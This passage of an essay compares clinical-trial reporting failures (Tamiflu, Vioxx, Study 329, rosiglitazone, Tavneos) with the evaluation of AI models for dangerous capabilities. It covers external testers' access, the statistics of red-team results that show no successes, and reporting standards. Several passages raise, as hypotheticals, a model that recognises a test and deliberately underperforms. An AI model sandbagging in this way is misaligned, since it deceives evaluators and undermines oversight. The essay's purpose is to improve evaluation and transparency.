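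Jefferson's team asked the article's authors for the data, and the authors referred them to Roche. The company offered access on condition that the reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement and keep the agreement secret, and the reviewers declined. In December 2009, when the *BMJ* and Channel 4 News publicised the dispute, Roche promised to release the full study reports, but it sent the reviewers only parts of ten reports.

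The reviewers then asked the European regulator, EMA, for the reports. EMA had started to release study reports on request in late 2010, after the European Ombudsman criticised it for withholding reports on anti-obesity drugs from two Danish researchers. In 2011 it sent Jefferson's team about 25,000 pages on Tamiflu, though it did not hold complete reports for every trial. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, calculated that about 60% of the patients in Roche's large treatment trials were in trials the company had never published, including the largest treatment trial. Roche handed over the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by the *BMJ*.

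*Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the reports. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and had no clear effect on hospital admissions. The share of patients reported to have pneumonia fell by 1 percentage point, but most trials relied on reports from patients or investigators, without a common definition or X-rays. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the difference was not significant. Someone reading only the journal articles could hardly have discovered how loosely the trials had measured pneumonia.

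The reports also showed side effects more clearly. For every 100 adults who took Tamiflu as a treatment, about 4 more felt nauseous and 5 more vomited than on placebo. In trials that gave the drug to healthy people to prevent influenza, psychiatric side effects were about 1 percentage point more common.

Roche rejected the conclusions, objecting that the reviewers had left out most of its trials and all the observational research, which compares patients whom doctors chose to treat with those they did not. The largest study of that kind, by Muthuri and colleagues (2014), used individual records of 29,234 hospital patients from the 2009 pandemic and found that treated patients had 19% lower odds of dying. Roche had funded the study, and doctors may have chosen to treat patients who differed from the rest in ways missing from the records.

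Dobson, Whitley and colleagues (2015) gave a stronger reply in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*. They had patient-level data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 patients, and worked for a foundation that had received a grant from the company. Among infected patients, 4.2% of those on Tamiflu had a chest complication that needed antibiotics, compared with 8.7% on placebo. Nine of the 1,591 infected patients on Tamiflu went to hospital, compared with 22 of 1,302 on placebo. The two teams agreed closely on nausea and vomiting, and both found that the drug shortened the illness by roughly a day or less.

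Most of their disagreement is about whom to count. Dobson and colleagues counted patients with laboratory evidence of influenza, since an antiviral can't help someone whose fever has another cause. Jefferson's team counted everyone treated for a flu-like illness, because doctors often prescribe the drug without a test. Jefferson's team also suspected that Tamiflu reduces the production of antibodies, which the trials used to diagnose infection. If so, the drug would influence who counts as infected, and the patients counted as infected in the drug and placebo groups would no longer differ only by chance.

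Later research supports the reviewers on hospital admissions, at least for outpatients. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula et al., 2023) pooled 15 trials and looked only at infected patients, as Dobson's team had. The risk ratio for admission was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 1.27, a range that runs from about half as many admissions to about a quarter more. Few outpatients are admitted to hospital, so even 15 trials can't settle whether the drug prevents admissions. The governments that bought the stockpiles were therefore paying mainly for a benefit that the trials had not established, though a cautious minister might have bought the drug anyway.

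The regulators had also reached different views. European regulators credited Tamiflu on their label with reducing chest complications, while the FDA stated on its own that nobody had shown that the drug prevented serious bacterial ones. The FDA's access to the data might explain the difference, but the agency may simply have demanded stronger proof.

### How researchers get reports and data now

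Under its Policy 0070, EMA publishes the clinical reports in companies' applications without waiting for a request. The policy covers applications made since 1 January 2015, whether or not the agency approved the drug, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*. Anyone can register to read the reports online, but EMA does not publish the patient-level data.

EMA released the first reports in October 2016 and stopped publishing new ones in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for covid-19 vaccines and treatments, then restarted in September 2023 with drugs that contained a new active substance. For most drugs from the years between, researchers had to request a report and wait for it.

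In 2019, Health Canada opened a similar portal, which covers medical devices as well as drugs. The department had previously asked researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, refused to sign one for reports on Tamiflu and several other products, and in 2018 a federal court ordered Health Canada to give him the documents without a signed agreement.

Researchers normally get patient-level data through a controlled-access platform. They submit a proposal with an analysis plan, a panel reviews it, and they sign an agreement not to try to identify patients. They then usually work on a secure server from which they can't download the records. In the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project, academics at Yale decide on requests for data from companies such as Johnson & Johnson. Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, offers trial data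 from many companies and universities.

For YODA's first project, the device maker Medtronic provided its data on Infuse, a protein that surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine, and two independent teams reanalysed the data. In 2013 both teams reported that Infuse had little or no practical advantage over a bone graft and that early journal articles had understated its harms.

Few researchers have used the platforms to check a sponsor's results in this way. *Characteristics of available studies and dissemination of research using major clinical data sharing platforms* (Vazquez, Gouraud and colleagues, 2021) counted 1,201 requests on four platforms, including YODA and Vivli. The platforms had approved 586 (49%), and 95 of those had led to an article in a peer-reviewed journal. Only four of the approved requests were for reanalysing or confirming earlier findings. Most researchers wanted to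 answer new questions, which is a good use of the data but does little to expose misleading results.

*Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim et al., 2014) identified 37 published reanalyses, of which 13 (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original article about which patients should be treated. Entirely independent authors carried out only five of the 37. The 35% probably overstates how often reanalysis would change the conclusions of ordinary trials, because a reanalysis that merely confirms the original is harder to publish.

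Naudet and colleagues (2018) avoided that bias by trying to reanalyse every eligible trial from two journals that require authors to share data, the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. They obtained adequate data for 17 of 37 trials and fully reproduced the primary results of 14. Of the other three, two contained errors that did not change the conclusions, and one did not describe its methods well enough to repeat them. These results are reassuring about the arithmetic in those 17 trials, but they can't be extended to the other 20. Reproducing a trial's results also doesn't show that its comparator was fair. Sometimes a reanalysis overturns a trial's conclusions, as happened with Study 329, GSK's trial of paroxetine in adolescents.

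### Privacy and trade secrets

Patients can sometimes be identified from trial records even after their names are removed. If a trial of a rare disease enrolled one 34-year-old woman from a small town, a neighbour might recognise her record and learn about her depression or HIV status. EMA and Health Canada suggest keeping the chance of matching a published record to the right person to no more than 0.09, or about 1 in 11. To meet this threshold, companies replace ages with ranges, shift dates or black out passages. Each change makes the reports less useful, particularly to anyone checking whether a side effect began before or after treatment.

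Companies also argue that study reports contain trade secrets. Arnold & Porter's *Transparency of preclinical and clinical trial* (2019) describes the controversy over EMA's willingness to disclose documents that companies had submitted for approval. A rival might use the reports to seek approval in a country that does not protect the original company's data. Roussakis's *Pharmaceutical Data Exclusivity in the Light of Access to Clinical Data* (2023) asks whether the agency shares too much, and weighs companies' proprietary rights against the public interest in disclosure.

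Companies can claim that study reports contain commercial secrets, but in practice this has justified few redactions. To black out a passage, a company must explain how publishing it would harm its economic interests or competitive position, National Law Review reports. In the first year of Policy 0070, EMA accepted such redactions on about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that study reports are not confidential by default, so a company must show what harm disclosure would cause.

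Privacy justifies keeping patient-level data on a secure server, but not withholding it from qualified researchers. It also doesn't justify keeping a whole study report secret when the company can remove the identifying details. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) counts trial participants among those who benefit from access. Those patients accepted risks partly so that doctors could learn from the results.

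### What outside testers of AI models can see

A system card, like a journal article, gives an outsider the developer's own account of its tests. The closest thing to patient-level data is the full set of transcripts of the model's attempts at each task. Scoring records show why a grader passed or failed an attempt. An outsider with both can see whether a model failed a virology task because it lacked the knowledge, because it refused, or because a software tool broke.

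Access to an AI model lets outsiders check more than they could with any medical document, because they can rerun the test themselves. Nobody can repeat a drug trial on the same patients. But the developer has to keep the same version of the model available, or outsiders will be testing a different product.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed what developers had given outside testers and proposed three levels of access. They matched the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail:

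| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning, including from versions without refusal training | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus training the model on the testers' own data and seeing the probability of each token | AL1, plus a detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
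| AL3 | AL2, plus the model's internal computations and fuller control of extra training | AL2, plus full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The extra access makes tests more sensitive. At AL1, testers must estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer by asking many times and counting. At AL2, they can read the probabilities directly, which gives a steadier estimate from fewer attempts. They can also train the model on examples of a task to see whether a hidden ability emerges. At AL3, they can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside testers who had tried this on a model whose developer keeps it private.

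Developers have often given testers much less. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, access that would not meet even AL1. OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to take this on trust, much as the Tamiflu reviewers had to in 2006. Under the proposed levels, testers would receive the full reports and transcripts only at AL3, which Charnock and colleagues regard as experimental. The FDA holds the equivalent for a typical new drug.

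AI developers' reasons for withholding access differ somewhat from those in medicine. Patient privacy is rarely an issue, but transcripts may contain instructions for working with a pathogen or ways around a model's safeguards. Token probabilities can help an outsider work out parts of the model's design, and testers who work for several developers might carry secrets between them. Supervising testers also takes up staff time and can delay a release.

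Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Testers could work through an interface that never releases the model itself, or read sensitive documents on the developer's premises using accounts that expire. They judge that developers could provide AL2 today, though they relied on public information and may have missed access that companies granted privately. More documents would help little if testers had only a few days to read them, so longer access probably has to come first.

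They also suggest confidentiality agreements, and the Tamiflu case is a reason to read the terms closely. An agreement that stops testers from publishing a pathogen's details protects the public, but one that lets the developer block the testers' conclusions or hide the agreement's existence would leave outsiders relying on the system card.

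## Why harms are underreported, and why this is the closest parallel to dangerous capability tests

A drug's sponsor gains when a trial finds a benefit and when it finds no harm. A small trial with careless measurements will probably fail to show either a benefit or a harm at the usual 5% significance level. Failing to show a benefit may keep the sponsor from getting approval, but failing to show a harm helps the sponsor, because many readers will take "no significant difference" to mean that the drug is safe.

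An AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities is usually in this second position. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has promised to add safeguards or withhold release, and both cost money. If the tests find nothing, the developer can go ahead with the release. Few attempts and weak elicitation therefore tend to help the developer, even if nobody intends this.

### How much a clean result rules out

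If each attempt independently has the same probability p of showing the harm, the chance that n attempts all show nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce this result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

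A trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000. A trial of 300 would miss it 74% of the time. Side effects that are also common illnesses, such as heart attacks, are even harder to detect, because some patients would have had them anyway and the trial has to show an increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the heart attack rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group.

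For an AI model, the attempts take the place of patients:

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts on its RNA test. Even with 50 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will more often than not show no successes, but an attacker who can try 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

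If the assumptions are wrong, these figures could err in either direction. Suppose a model always succeeds at one task in a hundred and always fails at the other 99. Its average success rate is still 1%, but trying a single task 100 times would help an attacker no more than trying it once. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms could fail all 50 attempts for the same reason, so they would count as little more than one. The figures also assume that both the grader and the attacker notice every success. An attacker gains less from one working design among 99 useless ones if they can't tell which one works. The bound applies only to the elicitation that the testers used, and an attacker with better tools may succeed much more often.

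Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change a reader's mind. AdvBench, a public test, has 520 harmful requests. A reader might initially think a model is equally likely to give harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. If all 520 answers are harmless, the reader should lower the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%. Even 100,000 attempts with no harmful answers could not halve the odds of the higher rate, compared with a rate half as high, if the higher rate was below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, developers should stop building larger tests of this kind and look for other evidence.

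A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can provide much more evidence than extra attempts. Kaur imagines a team of testers who would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure by that team would be as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers in the 0.1% case. The percentages are invented and would be hard to measure for a real team, but they show why readers can learn little from the number of attempts in a system card without an account of the elicitation.

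### Vioxx and the three missing heart attacks

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib, or Vioxx, in May 1999 as a safer alternative to older drugs that can damage the stomach. Sales reached $2 billion a year, according to Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009). Merck's VIGOR trial compared the drug with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drug, reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut. But patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible for the difference. The investigators suggested in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000 that naproxen protected the heart.

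Five years later the journal's editors published *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a warning about the article. The article's heart attack figures were based on 17 cases with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen, a relative risk of 4.25. Three more patients on rofecoxib had had heart attacks, which raised the total for that drug to 20 and the relative risk to 5.00 (confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). A memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two investigators had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart and circulatory problems from the manuscript two days before Merck's team first submitted it.

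Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal. The company had reported them to the FDA in August 2000, so the regulator had the full count before the trial was published without them. The FDA posted the figures on its website in February 2001. James Wright, an expert witness for law firms suing Merck, told CMAJ that the journal that published the trial should have acted then.

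The three cases changed the overall result only modestly, since a relative risk of 4.25 was already alarming. They mattered more for patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, among whom the count rose from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. The article had concluded that the risk differed between these patients and those who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts, and the editors called that conclusion misleading.

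The naproxen explanation probably reassured more doctors than the missing cases did. For naproxen alone to account for a fivefold difference, it would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks, or 40% at the low end of the confidence interval. The trial could not rule out such an effect, but the article presented the result as a reduction in risk with naproxen, so readers saw the more reassuring interpretation first.

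Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after finding that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. A pooled analysis reported by Medical Xpress found that trial data had pointed to a risk by December 2000. More than 80 million people had taken the drug, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, a 2026 study of British patient records. The study cites a trial with 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, and extrapolates to a possible 1.3 million worldwide. That total is very rough, because it applies one trial's rate to everyone who took Vioxx, however briefly. By the time of CMAJ's report, Merck faced some 9,200 lawsuits over the drug.

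A cut-off date is sensible if the sponsor sets it beforehand and reports what happened after it. In a trial of celecoxib, a rival painkiller, the published article reported that after six months patients had fewer ulcers than those on older drugs. The investigators already had the full 12 months of data, which showed no such advantage, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

### Study 329 and "emotional lability"

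GSK's Study 329, one of the paroxetine trials behind the New York lawsuit, shows how a company can record a harm and still make it hard to see. Investigators gave 275 adolescents with depression paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial by its original protocol, using the study report, the patient-level data and some of the forms doctors filled in for each patient.

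Paroxetine did not work better than placebo on any outcome in the protocol. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The 2001 article's only significant results came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. GSK's study report attributed these outcomes to an analysis plan written before unblinding, but the company did not produce the plan despite repeated requests.

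The three accounts of the trial also gave different numbers of patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour:

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

In most trials, doctors describe a side effect in their own words, and the sponsor's staff translate the description into a standard term so they can count similar events together. GSK used its own dictionary, which classed most of the suicidal events as "emotional lability", a term for rapid changes of mood. A doctor reading a table of side effects would be unlikely to guess that this term included suicide attempts. Le Noury and colleagues used MedDRA, the dictionary now standard among regulators and companies, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and attempted suicide. They coded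 the events without seeing which drug each patient had taken.

Grouping side effects hid the difference further. The 2001 article put psychiatric problems in a "nervous system" category along with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. It listed 115 events in this category on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, the figures are 61 and 15. The article also left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients.

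Such choices can decide whether a harm looks significant. A standard test for small numbers gives a p-value of about 0.2 for 5 cases against 1, which a sponsor can dismiss as chance, but about 0.02 for 11 against 2. Le Noury and colleagues ran no significance tests on harms because the trial was sized to test its primary outcomes. They criticised the 2001 article and GSK for dismissing harms because they were not statistically significant.

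Their own count also involved judgement. They included events from when patients were coming off the drug, which the company had assigned to a later phase of the trial, and they say that other reasonable choices would give different numbers. Some of them had joined the project because they already doubted the article. They could read the doctors' forms, about 77,000 pages, only through a slow remote viewer, and checked those of 93 patients. For the patients on paroxetine whose forms they checked, the clinical study report's listings left out 23 of 159 side effects, so these reports can be incomplete too.

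GSK has said that the article reflected the investigators' "honestly-held views". In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article. The journal has never retracted the article. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), the journal added a notice of concern in September 2025 and is still reviewing the article. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking a retraction because the lawyer who brought it had not shown that a journal article counts as a consumer product.

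AI testers face the same problem in classifying results when a model produces a half-correct attack plan, which they may record as a failure, a partial success or a refusal.

### Rosiglitazone and the limits of pooling

After the lawsuit over paroxetine, GSK had to post its trial results on an online register, including those for its diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia). In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials with 27,847 patients, many of them unpublished trials from the register. They found 43% higher odds of a heart attack with rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of death from heart disease were 64% higher, but this was just short of statistical significance. *Thiazolidinediones*, a history of this class of drug, reports that an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence showed a heart risk.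 The FDA added its most prominent type of warning to the label.

Other researchers soon disputed the statistics. None of the trials had set out to measure heart attacks, so most had recorded very few. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, a statistical paper from 2026, describes a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials. Fifteen had no major heart problems or strokes in any group, and another 21 had them in only one group. When one or both groups have no events, the odds ratio is zero, infinite or impossible to calculate. Analysts can leave such trials out or add a fraction of a case to every group. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that results based on so few events can vary substantially with reasonable choices of method. According to *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, the increase in heart attacks was no longer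 statistically significant under some alternative methods, although the estimated risk was still higher in every reanalysis.

Even a trial designed to study the heart left open whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks. European regulators asked for the trial in 2000, and the result, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that patients on rosiglitazone went to hospital or died from heart and circulatory disease about as often as those on other diabetes drugs (hazard ratio, a comparison of rates over time, 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks alone the ratio was 1.14, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 43% increase from 2007. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that an independent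 re-evaluation for the FDA by the Duke Clinical Research Institute later confirmed RECORD's findings.

The posted results let outsiders raise a question that GSK had little reason to raise, and that alone justified posting them. But they could not reveal heart attacks that the trials were too small to observe or had not looked for carefully. Publishing the results of weak AI tests would have the same limitation.

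### Harms in published and unpublished accounts

Vioxx and Study 329 are notorious, so they may not be typical. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies that compared journal articles with other sources, such as company reports and registers. Where both versions of the same trials were available, a median of 46% of the published versions gave information on side effects, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. In the eleven studies that counted individual side effects, the journal articles left out between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%.

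The effect on estimates of risk was much smaller. Golder and colleagues could compare 20 meta-analyses with and without the unpublished data. Adding the data narrowed the confidence interval in 15, but seldom changed the direction or significance of the result. In three, an increased risk became significant, and two of those concerned reboxetine. In a fourth, a significant risk disappeared. An article that omits half the adverse events in both groups will understate how common they were but get the ratio between the groups about right. Many of the intervals were also so wide that almost any new figure would have fallen inside them. The review, which included Study 329, may exaggerate the amount of missing information, because researchers are more likely to publish a comparison that finds a large discrepancy.

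In their Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found no clear difference between sponsored and other studies on harms, which seems odd if sponsors gain from finding none. That result rests on a small number of papers, and counting favourable conclusions is also a poor way to measure bias in the reporting of harms. Most trials are too small to show a significant harm, so nearly all can report a favourable result, whoever funded them. Such a count also relies on the published figures, so the 2001 article on Study 329 would have counted as favourable on safety.

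Independent researchers often report harms badly too, which would narrow any gap. *Harms of massage in persons with cancer or receiving treatment for cancer*, a review from August 2026, found that 34 of 63 studies reported nothing about side effects. The other 29 covered a median of 1.5 items on a checklist that includes how and when researchers collected data on side effects. No drug company has much to gain from hiding the harms of massage, and the researchers may not have expected any.

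Under the CONSORT 2025 guidance, researchers should explain how they defined and assessed harms and report all harms in each group. Compulsory fields in a trial register may work better than this guidance. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared the register entries and articles for 202 trials. The entries listed all serious side effects for each group in 99% of trials, compared with 63% for the articles.

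McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a counterpart for AI in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts, and they cite Vioxx as a warning. They ask developers to state which version of the model they tested, how many questions and runs they used, how uncertain the scores are, how they elicited the model's best performance and which safeguards were active. A developer that reports only tests with the safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around them. Where details could help an attacker, developers would give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from it. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it by fully describing a weak test.

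### Where the parallel breaks

Running another attempt with a model usually costs much less than enrolling another patient. Merck could not have added thousands of people to VIGOR in a week, but a developer can often run thousands more automated attempts in that time, so the developer has less excuse for a small sample. This doesn't hold for tests that need expert red teamers or a full day of computing for each attempt.

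A single success in an AI test is also stronger evidence than a single harm in a drug trial. One heart attack in a patient taking Vioxx could have been a coincidence. But if a model writes a working attack on a well-protected system and the testers can reproduce it, they have shown that the model can do it, however many earlier attempts failed.

The incentives also differ, because a drug company hardly ever gains from a side effect, while an AI developer may gain from appearing to have a powerful model. The skills a model needs to break into a network also help it find security flaws for defenders, and customers will pay for that. Investors may take a warning that a model may be too dangerous to release as a sign that its developer is ahead of its rivals. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it may have been candid, advertising its model, or both.

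Whether a developer has an incentive to find dangerous capabilities or to miss them probably depends on what it must do after a high score. If the score brings only publicity, the developer has good reason to work hard at elicitation. If it means a delayed release, expensive safeguards or fewer customers, the developer is in much the same position as Merck. Exaggerating the danger also does harm, since governments may restrict useful models or prepare for the wrong threat. McCaslin and colleagues want published tests to help outsiders avoid both too little caution and too much.

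## Independent monitoring committees and blinded judging of outcomes

In a double-blind trial, the doctors who treat the patients can't compare the two groups. If the imaginary heart tablet were causing strokes, each hospital might see one or two, and nobody would know that most of those patients were taking the drug. Sponsors of large trials therefore often appoint a data monitoring committee, a group outside the company that sees unblinded results while the trial is running. Many also appoint an adjudication committee, whose members decide by written rules whether each patient met an outcome. Both committees keep the sponsor's staff from making decisions that could favour the company.

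### How a data monitoring committee works

Under the ICH good clinical practice guideline, an independent monitoring committee reviews a trial's progress, safety data and most important results at intervals, and recommends whether the sponsor should continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA's 2006 guidance, which a 2024 draft would replace, recommends committees mainly for large trials that measure deaths or serious illness. US regulations require one only for some emergency research on patients who are too ill to consent.

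A committee can have as few as three members, usually doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. Some committees add an ethicist. A charter sets out how often they meet, what data they see and when they should consider stopping the trial. The sponsor's staff may attend the open part of a meeting, which covers recruitment and data quality without comparing the groups. In the closed session, the members review each group's results with the statistician who prepared the tables, who preferably has no other role in the trial. The sponsor normally receives only a recommendation, such as to continue the trial unchanged, because if it learned that its drug was narrowly behind, it could still change the size of the trial or the primary outcome.

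Each look at the results is another chance for luck to produce a significant difference. Suppose the tablet is useless and the committee looks five times, at equal intervals. If it stopped the trial the first time p fell below 0.05, it would wrongly declare success in about 14% of such trials instead of 5%. A stopping boundary prevents this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. A common version, named after the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming, is very strict early on:

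| Look | Chance of a false success so far, if p < 0.05 is enough | p needed under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.041 |

With this boundary, the overall chance of a false success stays at 5%. A p-value of 0.016, the result of the tablet trial described earlier, would not justify stopping at the third look but would count as a success at the fifth. Committee members also use judgement, and may recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than they would require for benefit.

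Even a legitimate early stop tends to exaggerate the benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has made the drug look better than it is. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 trials of the same questions that did not. The risk ratios in the trials that stopped early were on average 0.71 times those in the others. If the other trials showed a drug cutting risk by 20%, the trials that stopped early would typically show a cut of about 43%.

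The committee can only make recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to follow them. The committee has more influence when someone other than the sponsor also hears its advice. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee told the company and US health officials that it was concerned about outdated data in the announcement, and a government research institute made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca soon published an updated figure of 76%. The correction was small, but the public might not have learned of the committee's objection if the committee had told only the company.

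The sponsor also usually chooses and pays the monitoring committee's members. The FDA advises against appointing people with a serious financial interest in the result, but accepts that members will be paid. In Merck's VIGOR trial of Vioxx, the committee saw more deaths and heart problems in one group and let the trial continue. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reported that the chair's family owned more than $70,000 of Merck shares and that the chair received a consulting contract from the company shortly before the trial ended. This doesn't show that money influenced the decision, since a committee without such ties might also have let the trial continue. Articles rarely list members' financial interests, so it is hard to tell how common these ties are.

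### How far blinding changes a judgement

An adjudication committee reviews outcomes reported by hospitals. If a doctor suspects a heart attack, for example, staff collect the heart tracing, blood tests and notes, and remove anything that reveals which treatment the patient received. Two assessors then typically compare the file with a written definition independently, and a third settles any disagreement. Under the ICH guideline, the assessors should normally be blinded even if the trial is not.

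The best evidence that blinding matters comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, neurologists who knew which treatment each patient had received saw a benefit from one of the treatments, but blinded neurologists did not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 such trials in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average (confidence interval 4% to 57%). Most of the outcomes needed a good deal of judgement, so the figure would not apply to deaths.

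Other comparisons found smaller effects or none. *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates* (2016), a Cochrane review of 47 trials, found that committees and hospital doctors produced the same estimates of treatment effects on average (ratio 1.00, interval 0.97 to 1.04). Such agreement is expected when the hospital doctors are blinded too. A committee is therefore most useful when the doctors know the treatment and the outcome is open to interpretation. But it can judge only the files it receives, so whoever selects the files can still bias the result.

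### Nine patients in the Tavneos trial

ANCA-associated vasculitis is a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels. Doctors treat it partly with steroids, which can cause diabetes, fractures and infections. The small company ChemoCentryx developed avacopan, sold as Tavneos, to reduce the need for steroids. In its ADVOCATE trial, 331 patients received either avacopan or gradually reduced doses of the steroid prednisone, along with other standard drugs.

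The two primary outcomes were remission at 26 weeks and sustained remission at 52 weeks. To be in remission, a patient needed a score of zero on a scale of disease activity and had to have taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Steroids taken for another reason, such as an allergic reaction, did not rule out remission, so ChemoCentryx gave a blinded adjudication committee the job of deciding why each patient had taken them.

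An April 2026 FDA notice in the Federal Register describes what happened next. On 5 November 2019, the contract research organisation Medpace certified that the data were clean, locked the database and unblinded it. Three days later, ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer received the results. Avacopan was non-inferior to prednisone at both time points but missed superiority at 52 weeks (p = 0.1025). "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here", he wrote to the company's head of biostatistics. They asked for checks of the data and the analysis, and neither check found errors.

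The head of biostatistics then searched the unblinded data for patients with a disease score of zero who had recently taken steroids and whom the committee had judged not to be in remission. He and the chief medical officer also looked for patients whose missing visits had been handled wrongly. They picked nine patients, six on avacopan and three on prednisone. Before sending the files out, they had a statistician calculate whether the result would be significant if five of the avacopan patients were reclassified as in sustained remission, and it was.

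The chair of the adjudication committee, who was still blinded, judged the nine again and changed those five. None of the three prednisone patients could have affected the result at 52 weeks, because two had left the trial early and the third had taken steroids that ruled out sustained remission. Medpace locked the database a second time on 20 November. ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only the second analysis, and the agency approved the drug in October 2021.

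The table gives the results for sustained remission at 52 weeks, including those from a later rejudging at Duke University. Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, published all three sets of figures in its defence of the drug (Amgen, 2026). Its p-values are one-sided, so they are doubled here to match the FDA's. The differences are adjusted for the type of patient, so they do not exactly equal the gaps between the percentages.

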